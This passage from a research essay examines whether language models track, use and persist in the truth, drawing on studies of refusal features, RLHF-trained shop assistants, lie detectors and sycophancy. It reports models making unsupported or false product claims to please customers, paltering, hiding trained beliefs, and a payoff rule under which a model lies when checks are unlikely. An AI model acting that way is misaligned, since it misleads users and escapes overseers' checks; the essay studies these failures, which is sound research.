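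Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also large, about twice the usual size of the model's internal activity.

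The researchers found the features with a tool trained on the base model, but the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Learning to predict text apparently gave the model a signal for whether it recognised a name, and later training connected that signal to saying "I don't know". This suggests that training a model to abstain can use an existing signal instead of creating a new one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, appears to answer or decline depending on whether it recognises the subject of a question. Features that lead it to decline are active by default when a user asks a question. If it recognises the subject, other features suppress them and it answers. It says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When researchers artificially activated the features for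 a known subject, it named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

This mechanism can fail because a model may recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for known subjects were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. Asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. Recognising Karpathy's name had suppressed a refusal that would have been correct. People make a similar mistake when they are sure of a quiz answer because they know a lot about the person it concerns.

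These are case studies of a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer a question about Jordan, so the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

A model's familiarity with a person is some guide to whether it knows a particular fact about them, because the more it has read about them, the more likely it is to have read that fact. But familiarity is only an estimate of how much the model knows about the person, so a model can be familiar with someone and still not know the answer to a question about them.

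Models contain signals that are more closely tied to the answer, but they don't always use them. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The model had still answered every question in this comparison. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names.

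### Animals that decline hard tests

Psychologists have argued for decades about when declining a test shows that an animal is monitoring its own uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues took their design from this research and cite an experiment in which rats could decline a test.

In the 1990s, the psychologist David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a particular high tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was just below the high one, where it also made most of its mistakes. Smith took this as a sign that the dolphin felt uncertain. Critics replied that the dolphin could have learned a simpler rule. Answering those tones often led to a delay and no reward, so it might have learned to press the third paddle when it heard them, just as it had learned to press the other two for high and low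 tones.

Robert Hampton designed an experiment in 2001 that makes this rule harder to apply. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test on it or to decline for a smaller but certain reward. It had to choose before it saw the test, so nothing on the screen showed how hard the test would be. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on forced ones, and they usually declined when Hampton had shown no picture. They seemed to be responding to whether they remembered.

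The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that such animals respond to the state of their memory, but he denies that they need to think about it. On his account, a monkey with a weak memory of the picture only weakly expects a reward for any choice in the test, so it finds the certain reward more attractive and takes it. Its decision depends on how strongly it believes something about the world, and it doesn't need a further belief that its memory is poor.

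A version of each objection applies to language models. A model could have learned from its training text or its fine-tuning that people decline certain kinds of question, as the dolphin may have learned to avoid certain tones. The controls for difficulty, topic and wording address this, though imperfectly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested the same possibility with a game in which models can delegate a question instead of answering it. Most models' decisions followed their earlier uncertainty, even after the analysis controlled for surface features. But the paper describes the ability as limited and dependent on context, and acknowledges that the game reduces but does not eliminate the models' tendency to give whatever response their training has made likely in that setting.

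The four-phase study also includes a comparison like Hampton's, because the models had to answer every question in the first phase and could choose which to answer in the second. All four were more accurate when they could choose, though Gemma's accuracy rose only from 55% to 57%. Unlike the monkeys, the models could see the answer options when deciding whether to answer. In Gemma, the signs of confidence appeared only after it had read the options, which suggests that its confidence came from comparing them rather than from a general sense of whether it knew the answer.

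This makes an account like Carruthers's easy to construct. On such an account, the model picks the strongest of five options, which are the four answers and declining. When none of the answers is very probable, declining is more likely to be the strongest option, and the model needs no estimate of its own reliability. Kumaran and colleagues reply that stated confidence predicts declining separately from token probabilities. To state its confidence, the model has to evaluate an answer it has already given, so they think declining also draws on some such evaluation. They add that their results are consistent with this reading but do not establish it. Since stated confidence was barely related to being right, it may partly reflect a general hesitancy about some questions, which would make a model both rate its answer low and decline.

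The second premise doesn't depend on who is right about this. It requires a model's estimate to control the model's output, and a probability that wins or loses a competition can do that even if the model has no thoughts about itself. Carruthers's account challenges the claim that models have metacognition, the ability to monitor and control their own thinking. The simpler rule that critics attributed to the dolphin is a bigger problem for the premise, because a model that had learned only which questions to avoid would not be using an estimate of whether its answer was right.

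### Asking for help and searching

Inquiry, the last of the four marks of concern for truth, requires a model to take steps to find out what it doesn't know. The final phase of the four-phase study offers a little evidence of this, because declining to answer meant asking another model for advice. All four models asked more often when they were less confident. But the prompt told them when to ask, and they received no advice, so the study shows only that models can ask for help at roughly the right moments when instructed to. Delegating a question is also weak evidence of inquiry, because the model may learn nothing from it.

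Many chatbots can now search the web, which allows a more realistic test of whether confidence governs what a model does. Yona and colleagues argue that a model that can search still needs a sense of what it knows, to decide when to search and how much to trust what it finds.

Suppose that a model has a probability p of being right from memory and s of being right after a search, and that a search costs as much as k right answers. It should then search when

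p < s − k.

Take two of the imaginary models from earlier. Model A is always 60% confident, while Model B is 90% confident on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and both are calibrated. If s is 0.95 and k is 0.1, A should search every time, which earns it 0.85 a question on average. B should search only when it is 30% confident, which earns it

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.875.

B gains very little from its better sense of what it knows, because the penalty for searching, k, is small. If k rises to 0.3, B scores 0.775 and A only 0.65. A developer whose model can search quickly and cheaply therefore has little reason to teach it to recognize when a search is unnecessary.

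Confidence is also useful when a search result contradicts what the model remembers. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the page is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the model's. If the model was 95% sure of its answer, the odds were 19 to 1 in its favour. The page's disagreement divides those odds by 4, leaving 4.75 to 1, so the model should still be 83% sure and keep its answer. If it was only 60% sure, it should end up 27% sure and accept the page's answer. A model that can't tell these cases apart will treat every contradicting page the same way, whether by accepting its answer or by ignoring it.

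Yona and colleagues say that current search agents lack this awareness and use tools more than they need to, citing 2025 work by Qian and colleagues and others. If so, these models search even when they already know the answer, and their confidence has little effect on whether they search.

Needless searching is poor evidence either way about whether a model cares about being right. A scholar who checks every date, even those she knows well, wastes time but cares about the truth. A program that sends every question to a search engine would also search needlessly, without detecting any uncertainty. Stronger evidence would come from cases where searching has a significant downside or nobody has asked for it, and the model searches when it is unsure and answers directly when it is sure. Neither the experiments on asking for help nor the reports of needless searching include such a case.

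### Which models show which marks

| Models | Tracking | Use | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B | Moderate (AUROC 0.68 to 0.75) | Partial: confidence predicts declining, but they decline many questions they could answer | Ask for help more often when unsure, if told to |
| Gemma 3 27B | Weak (AUROC 0.63) | Partial: steering changes how often it declines, but it selects poorly | The same, with carefully chosen wording |
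| Llama 3.1 70B | Not reported | Little sign of it: declined 4% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Register whether a name is familiar | Familiarity affects refusal, sometimes wrongly | Not tested |

A weak form of the second premise therefore holds for several models. Their confidence influences whether they answer, and the steering experiment makes it unlikely that question difficulty alone explains the link. But "governs" is too strong a word for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69%, and better use of its confidence signal could have raised this to about 82%. None of the models in the table is a leading one today, and newer models may use their confidence signals better.

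## What happens when approval and truth pull apart

Persistence, the third of the four marks of concern for truth, requires a model to keep basing what it says on its estimate of the truth when reward or approval favours a different answer. Calibration scores don't measure this. Most tests of abstention don't either, because they give the model no reason to prefer a particular falsehood. A better test would have the model act as a shop assistant for a customer who hopes to hear "yes" when the true answer is "no".

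### Selling a television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, set such a test in an online shop. A customer asks an AI assistant which of three products has a certain feature. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of features, which may be incomplete. In one scenario the customer wants a television with an OLED screen, but the table gives no panel type for two of the sets and lists the third as LED.

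The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of its entry, in which the feature was listed as present, listed as absent or not mentioned. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would be most pleased to find the feature at the lowest price, so the assistant had the most to gain from saying "yes". A second language model then judged what the assistant had claimed.

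They tested two small open models before and after RLHF that rewarded them for satisfying the user immediately. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| Feature in the assistant's table | Assistant claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so the table supported about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. Llama-2-7b changed similarly. Its unsupported positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was not stated, and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. The training achieved its purpose, since more than 80% of responses now earned the top satisfaction rating.

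When the table didn't mention the feature, the trained assistant asserted something it had no information about, which is close to Frankfurt's description of bullshit. When the table listed the feature as absent, the assistant contradicted information it had, which looks more like lying. But a salesman who says "yes" whatever the facts are is bullshitting in both cases. The trained assistant came close to doing this, though it still said "yes" less often when the feature was listed as absent.

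### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues also propose a measure of indifference to truth, which they call the Bullshit Index. It compares p, the probability that the model privately gives to a statement, with y, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of p for the statements the model claims are true and false, respectively, σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim.

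Suppose an assistant is 90% confident that each product in one half of its catalogue has a feature, and 10% confident that each product in the other half does. If it says "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says "yes" for 70% of the products that it thinks probably lack the feature, r falls to 0.42 and the index rises to 0.58. If it instead says the opposite of what it believes about every product, r is −1 and the index is 0 again. This fits Frankfurt's account, because a consistent liar's claims depend on what he believes.

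After RLHF, the index in the shop was higher by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

The index works only if both beliefs and claims vary. Liang and colleagues report scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a second set of scenarios, in which the assistant has a role such as car salesperson. A score near 1 is meant to indicate indifference to truth, but they calculated these scores only from scenarios in which the assistant had negative information about a product and should have disclosed it. An assistant that always disclosed it would make the same kind of claim every time, and the correlation would be undefined. An assistant that occasionally failed to disclose it, at random, would score close to 1. These scores therefore can't be used to tell an honest model from an indifferent one.

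The sample responses fall between the two. When GPT-4o-mini had to sell a used car with engine misfires, it mentioned the misfires but added that they might be an easy fix for someone handy. The shop results are more informative than these scores because the features there varied between products.

### Uncommitted or confused

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF leaves a model less "confused about the truth" than "uncommitted to reporting it". If they are right, the training preserved tracking but not persistence, which would be strong evidence against the third premise for these models.

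The rise in the index doesn't establish this by itself, because the index would also rise if training made the measurement of belief less reliable. However, the association between the assistant's claims and the table did weaken, falling from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. We still need to know whether the model had stopped representing what the table contained.

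Llama-3-8b's answers after training suggest that it hadn't entirely lost track of the truth. It still said that the feature was absent in 25.8% of the cases where it was, compared with 5.8% where the table didn't mention it and 1.2% where it was present. The model also only had to read the relevant fact in its prompt, not recall it from training. This makes it more plausible that the model was uncommitted to reporting the truth than that it couldn't tell what was true, though it doesn't show how often the model registered the fact and said something else.

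How far the result extends to other models is less clear. A customer who rates an assistant before the television arrives can't penalise a false claim about its screen, so the reward did little to encourage accuracy. Developers of commercial chatbots use a wider mixture of rewards. The models tested are also small, and Meta released them in 2023 and 2024.

The same training had weaker effects outside the shop. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of bullshit:

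- empty rhetoric, which sounds good but adds nothing
- weasel words, such as "studies suggest"
- unverified claims
- paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true

In the shop, these kinds of bullshit increased by 27% to 58%, compared with 8% to 10% in the scenarios with assigned roles and 4% to 10% on political questions, so part of what the models learned was probably specific to selling. These counts are less certain than the figures for false claims, because human judges barely agreed on what counted as each kind.

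### How to find out what a model believes

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token of its response. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives reasons to distrust such measures. A model can answer a question about its beliefs without using the information that guides its other answers, because it only has to produce a reply that suits its training. Anything in the prompt can affect that reply, so no way of asking is neutral.

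Reading beliefs from a model's internal numbers has problems too. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b to recognise true statements. The probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in simple sentences but isn't a representation of truth.

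Even when a good probe disagrees with a model's answer, the model may not be lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe a model that answered "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on the same model favoured "no". They examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Most occurred when the probe or the model was unsure. Often the probe was more accurate only because it was better calibrated, or because it and the model did well on different questions. In four of the six pairings of model and question set, combining the probe with the model's answer was more accurate than using the probe alone.

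Only one set of questions had many cases where a model was confidently wrong and its probe confidently right, and the probes also made many errors on that set. Liu and colleagues conclude that models and probes disagree mostly because they reach answers by different routes, not because the model secretly intends to give a wrong one. A gap between a model's measured belief and its claim in the shop could likewise arise because the two prompts draw on different information.

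Better measures combine many responses. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Most of these criteria can't be tested with a single first-token probability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model only if the model's answers to several related questions agree, and reports that larger models pass this check more often.

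In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, bets and decisions. They then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back.

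For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, and a single probability stated by the model was over 90% as useful as all the other responses together. For weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer guide to their other responses. This supports using simple questions to measure belief in current leading models, but gives less support to Liang and colleagues' results, which come from much weaker models.

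A test of claims can also miss dishonesty that involves no false claim. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead people without stating falsehoods. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of bullshit reduced the value of customers' choices in their shop. The figure for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after it. An assistant that only paltered could still have a Bullshit Index of 0.

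### Whether hedges match internal uncertainty

Users' preference for confident answers can also change what a model says. Yona and colleagues propose that models should have faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence they express in words matches their intrinsic confidence. Intrinsic confidence in an answer is low if the model would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again. By this standard, "I'm not sure" is faithful if the model's answers conflict, even if the answer it gives is right.

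Their definition comes from a 2024 study led by Yona, which found that leading models of the time usually sounded confident even when their intrinsic confidence was low. They report that prompting, fine-tuning, and changing models' internal activity have since shown promising results. They also cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models were better at expressing their confidence, though such models often make up more facts.

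A calibrated model can still state every answer as plain fact. To address this, *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) suggests comparing the average confidence of a model's wording with the average strength of its evidence, and aiming for a ratio of about 1. But a model could reach that ratio by hedging answers it has good evidence for and asserting answers it doesn't, because the errors would cancel out. Faithful uncertainty avoids this by requiring a match for each answer.

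Faithful uncertainty, which means matching a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence, should be easier to achieve than accuracy because it depends only on what is inside the model. In Williams's terms, it tests Sincerity rather than Accuracy. Yona and colleagues call the confident errors that a faithful model still makes "honest mistakes".

However, a model could also become faithful in an unhelpful way. Suppose a model gives the same answer 70 times in 100 and is right 70% of the time, and preference training then makes it give that answer 99 times in 100. If it now states the answer without a hedge, its words match its intrinsic confidence better than before, but only because training removed the uncertainty. A test of persistence should therefore check both whether the uncertainty survived and whether the wording matches it.

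Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that a model hedges at unfamiliar names merely out of habit. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of training examples labelled "I don't know" soon becomes inaccurate, because what the model knows changes as it trains.

### When the user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them to win approval, whatever the facts. A common test is to object to a model's answer and see whether the model changes it. Changing an answer isn't always a fault, though, because the objection may be good evidence that the answer is wrong.

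A fair test would raise the same objection to right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a user replies to every answer with "I don't think that's correct". A model that always gives way would abandon all 70 right answers. If the model's confidence determines how it responds, it should abandon a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Counting only how often a model holds its position would give the top score to one that never gives way, even though it would keep all 30 wrong answers.

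DeVilling gives an example from October 2024 in which a commercial model was right to concede. The model had said that the time in Tokyo was 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to the current time, it apologised and said that it shouldn't have given one. But a model that agreed with every objection would have written the same thing.

In some of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, the user invites the model to agree with something false. In one, they told GPT-4o-mini to promote a high-risk investment fund with opaque strategies, and the user said, "I'm assuming the risks aren't really a concern, right?" The model replied that every investment carries some risk, but then promoted the fund's potential returns and presented its opaque strategies as a source of flexibility. It partly resisted the user's suggestion, even though its instructions also favoured agreement.

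When the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four kinds of bullshit generally became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conflict of interest in the prompt caused these changes without any further training.

Sahoo trained a model by rewarding it for agreeing with planted errors, and measured its confidence on ordinary exam questions. The results show whether the training affected the model's estimates in general, but not whether the model would keep a right answer when a user disputed it, so their relevance here is limited.

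The examples from Liang and colleagues and from DeVilling involve models from 2024 and early 2025. They show how approval can influence an answer, but not how often today's leading models abandon correct answers under pressure.

### Asking a model to confess

Another approach is to let the model make its claim under pressure and then ask it whether the claim was true. If it answers no, it probably had the relevant information when it made the claim but didn't use it.

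In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that models were fairly good at classifying their own statements as truthful or not, including lies that researchers had trained them to tell, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Using a model trained to be honest as the classifier raised the figure to 0.88. But researchers had trained the lying models only to lie, not to defend their lies when questioned, so a more consistent liar might be harder to catch.

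In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, after checking in the models' written reasoning that they held it. Detectors that used internal numbers or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning did well (0.82 balanced accuracy), partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

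Cases where a model doesn't confess are harder to interpret. If Joglekar and colleagues' models didn't confess because they couldn't detect that they had made up facts, that was a failure of tracking, and we learn little about persistence from it.

The assistant in the shop is a better subject for this test because its prompt contains the table that contradicts its claim. Researchers could ask it after each sale whether the table supported what it had told the customer. If it usually answered correctly, this would support the view that RLHF had made it uncommitted to the truth rather than confused about it.

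### Does preference training make indifference structural?

DeVilling argues that indifference to truth is built into any model trained with RLHF because of what the reward measures, and is not just a matter of individual failures. The argument has three premises.

1. A statement is bullshit if what governs it is the impression it makes on its audience and not the evidence for it.
2. RLHF rewards the impression that an answer makes on raters, and contains no reward for truth.
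3. What a system is rewarded for in training governs what it says afterwards.

It follows that models trained with RLHF produce bullshit, however well calibrated they are and however often they are right.

The first premise, like Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting, applies Frankfurt's idea to systems without minds. It also makes the charge partly testable, because researchers can change the evidence or the audience and see which affects the answer.

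The second premise is too strong. Suppose that raters give one point to a right answer, and also to a wrong answer if they miss the error. They give nothing to a wrong answer whose error they catch, and u points to "I don't know". If they catch a share d of errors, an answer with a probability p of being right earns on average

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − p).

This rises with p whenever d is above zero, so the reward favours truth to the extent that raters can recognise errors. But answering still earns more than "I don't know" whenever

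d(1 − p) < 1 − u.

Suppose u is 0.5. If raters catch 40% of errors, the model should always answer, even when it is certain to be wrong. If they catch 80%, it should decline when its chance of being right is below 37.5%. The same reward can therefore favour both true answers over false ones and bluffing over admitting ignorance. DeVilling is right about the bluffing but wrong to conclude that truth has no effect on the reward.

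The third premise infers how the trained system works from what training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein criticise a similar inference, that models don't track truth because they are trained to predict text. A system can track truth as a means to some other goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproductive success rather than true beliefs, yet left us able to track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model may have to get a great deal right to please raters on thousands of subjects.

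DeVilling could reply that tracking the truth as a means to an end isn't the same as caring about it. The shop case gives this reply some support, because the trained assistant still showed signs of registering what was in its table but mostly said what would please the customer. We would expect this of a system that uses the truth only where it helps to win approval. The case shows only that training for approval can produce such a system.

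DeVilling presents the paper as conceptual and its examples as illustrations, so the paper doesn't show how common the effect is. Some of the examples are also ambiguous. Invented legal cases and code libraries may come from a reward for sounding authoritative, but a model trained only to predict text would invent them too.

### When training rewards accuracy

The structural argument applies only to models whose training rewards only the impression their answers make. It doesn't cover training on verifiable rewards, or the training in which Damani and colleagues penalised inaccurate confidence. Anthropic reports that fine-tuning for honesty, combined with suitable prompts, raised its models' honesty to 65% on its tests, which still leaves about a third of responses short of the standard.

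DeVilling proposes rewarding models for confidence that their evidence justifies. If this would work, indifference to truth results from particular rewards, not from language models in general. "Structural" is accurate for a given training method, but misleading if it suggests that developers can't change the structure.

But the reward-seeker objection applies here too. If rewarding a model for approval doesn't show that it is indifferent to truth, rewarding it for accuracy doesn't show that it cares about truth either.

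A narrower version of DeVilling's argument still holds. On many questions, neither a rater nor a program can tell whether an answer is right. Examples include questions about an obscure historical detail or someone's motives, and requests for advice whose results will take years to appear. Here, a reward based on immediate judgments favours whatever looks right. A model may still answer honestly if what it learned from questions with checkable answers carries over. Researchers could test whether it does.

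### An experiment to separate concern from a payoff rule

An experiment to distinguish concern for truth from following a payoff rule would keep a model's knowledge fixed while changing what it could gain by saying something false. The experiment could use the online shop, with three additions.

- Reward: in some conditions a sale earns points, in others an accurate answer does, and in others nothing depends on the answer.
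- Audience: the customer is sometimes an expert and sometimes a beginner, and sometimes hopes for one answer and sometimes for another.
- Detectability: the prompt gives the probability that someone will check the claim.

A payoff rule makes a precise prediction about these conditions. Suppose that a false claim earns g points if nobody catches it and loses f points if someone does, while an honest "no" earns nothing. If the probability of being caught is d, the false claim has a positive expected value when

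(1 − d)g − df > 0, or d < g/(g + f).

Suppose a model gains 1 point of approval when a false claim goes unnoticed and loses 3 when it is caught. A model that maximizes expected approval will make the claim whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%, while a model that cares about the truth will not make it even then.

| Situation | A payoff rule predicts | Concern for truth predicts |
|---|---|---|
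| A false claim pays, and someone will check it | Honest answers | Honest answers |
| A false claim pays, and nobody can check it | False claims | Honest answers |
| An accurate claim pays | Honest answers | Honest answers |
| Nothing depends on the claim | Either | Honest answers |

Most existing tests resemble the situations in which both explanations predict honesty. Only the second row clearly separates them.

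A model could give honest answers in every row just from a habit of repeating whatever the table contains. To test for this, researchers could include signs that an entry is wrong, such as a photograph that contradicts it, and give the model a way to check. A model with only the habit would repeat the entry, while one that cared about the truth would check it or mention the conflict, at least when checking was easy. This would also test whether the model inquires when it has reason to doubt an entry.

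Keeping a model's knowledge fixed is difficult. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. If a larger reward leads a model to reason differently, its actual belief may change. Researchers would therefore have to measure belief after the reasoning, in a separate copy of the conversation that doesn't mention the reward.

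It is also hard to test a model with rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that we can offer a model a bet but can't pay it, and that it is unclear whether it would care about the money. A model that lies when promised points in a prompt may just be playing the part that the prompt describes. Varying the prompt tests whether a model's disposition holds under pressure. Researchers could instead train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them on unfamiliar subjects, but training may change what a model is disposed to care about, so this would test how easily developers can replace the disposition.

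The model may also doubt a prompt that says nobody will check its answers. If it recognises an experiment, it may expect researchers to read every answer and so behave honestly anyway. Researchers could test whether it believes the prompt by asking it, in a separate conversation, how likely a check is.

### How near existing studies come

Liang and colleagues meet two of the requirements. They control what the assistant knows by giving it a table, and they compare its answers before and after training with a different reward. But the customer can never see the features, and the researchers don't vary the chance that someone will check a claim. Their results show that the models did not stay honest under the new reward, but not whether the trained models would have been more honest with a customer who could catch them.

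The closest study is Smolin and Wilder's work on belief and payoffs. They kept each case the same, varied the consequences of a decision, and described those consequences in three ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability of an event was above 20%, to decide whether to accept a bet that would win four points or lose one, or to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. All three descriptions call for the same decision. Weaker models often decided differently depending on the description, and many were more reluctant to act when it involved a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came close to the correct threshold under all three.

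A decision ought to change when its consequences do, so this doesn't show a lack of persistence. A doctor may order a test for a disease she thinks unlikely if missing it would be very serious, but she shouldn't change her report of how likely the disease is. Smolin and Wilder gave the models no reason to misreport a probability, so their study tests whether the models' beliefs guide their decisions, not whether they stay honest when they have a reason not to. It does show that strong models can adjust their behaviour closely to a stated payoff. They could therefore easily follow a payoff rule in the shop, so their honesty where claims are easy to check would be weak evidence that they care about truth.

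Cooney's models could serve as a control. Researchers know what these models were trained to hide, so a method that failed to detect the gap between their beliefs and their claims would be too unreliable for the main experiment. A combined study could measure belief from many responses, as Smolin and Wilder do, and use Liang and colleagues' shop to create the temptation. It would still have to add customers who differ in what they hope to hear and whether they can check the answer.
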